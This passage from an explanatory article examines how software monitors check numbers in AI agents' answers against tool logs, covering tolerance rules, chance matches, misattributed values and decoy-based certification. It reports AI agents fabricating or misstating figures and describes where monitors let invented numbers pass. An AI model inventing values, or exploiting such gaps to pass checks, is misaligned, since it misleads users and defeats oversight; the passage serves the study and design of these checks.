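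The monitor helped least when a tool returned incomplete data without an error. Fabricated answers fell only from 38.3 to 32.1 percent in those runs, and Sonnet did not intervene in most of them because it does so only after a visible error. The code can't help much either, since a total computed from half the rows is consistent with the log if the agent received only those rows. The code also passes an answer if only one of its main values appears in the log. If get_weather returned only a temperature of 20 degrees, the answer "20 degrees with 60 percent humidity" would pass.

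### Why values are hard to match

Matching can easily go wrong. One rule in Gurram's monitor looks for unsupported numbers, but only 24 percent of the answers it withheld were wrong, compared with 56 percent of all answers. This was partly because the rule mistook list numbers and parts of dates for values that a tool should have returned.

Rounding causes trouble even when the software finds the right number. If the weather service returns 19.6 degrees and the model reports 20, an exact comparison rejects a perfectly good answer. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, who checked numbers in research papers written by AI agents, allow for the precision of the claim. A reported number v with d decimal places matches a logged number u if

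|u − v| ≤ ½ × 10^(−d)

A report of "20" therefore matches anything from 19.5 to 20.5, while "20.0" matches only 19.95 to 20.05.

The right tolerance depends on the use. Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, suggests that a provider of drug doses might require an exact match, while a statistics agency might allow economic growth to be rounded to one decimal place. A looser rule accepts more legitimate answers but also more guesses. If the true temperature was 20 and the software allowed a difference of one degree, a model that invented 19, 20 or 21 would pass.

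Figures the model calculates may not appear in the log. To check an average temperature for the week, the software has to work out which readings the model averaged and repeat the calculation. The monitor by Kaynar and colleagues sometimes rejected correct answers because it misinterpreted what a task asked for, such as a total converted to another unit. A summary such as "mild and mostly dry" contains no number to look up in the log.

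A forged number can also match the log by chance. If a weather service returns hourly temperatures for a week, the log contains 168 readings, which probably include every whole degree between the week's low and high. Almost any plausible temperature the model invents will then match one of them. A genuine number can also match the log and still be wrong, as when the model gives Osaka's temperature for Tokyo.

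Mix-ups of this kind are common. About four in five of the unsupported numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. A check that only searched for the number accepted 87 to 95 percent of these. One paper reported a result of 0.1000, which appeared 24 times in the files, and the closest match was a configuration setting.

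*NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in answers about company filings. GPT-6 Astra reported that an investment group held 256 shares in a company. That number was in a filing, but it was the holding of one firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645 shares. Across the three models tested, between 67.5 and 81.8 percent of the claims that failed any check gave a value that matched its source but misstated what the value meant.

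Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore compare the words around a number in the paper with the words around it in the log. They repeat the search with ten slightly different numbers, such as 0.4573 and 0.4593 for a claim of 0.4583. The software certifies the claim only if the claimed number fits its context well and better than all ten decoys. Human reviewers agreed with 78 of the 85 claims it certified.

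The software traded coverage for this accuracy, certifying only about 23 percent of all claims. Reviewers could trace most of the uncertified claims, 57 percent in one sample and 72 percent in another, so a harness that blocked every uncertified number would block more genuine results than unsupported ones.

Solatorio's system avoids this by marking the numbers that match a record and leaving the rest unmarked. The program that displays the answer adds the mark, so the model can't produce it by writing a tick or the word "verified". The system can check only numbers that the model has linked to a record, so a correct temperature without a link looks the same to the user as an invented one.
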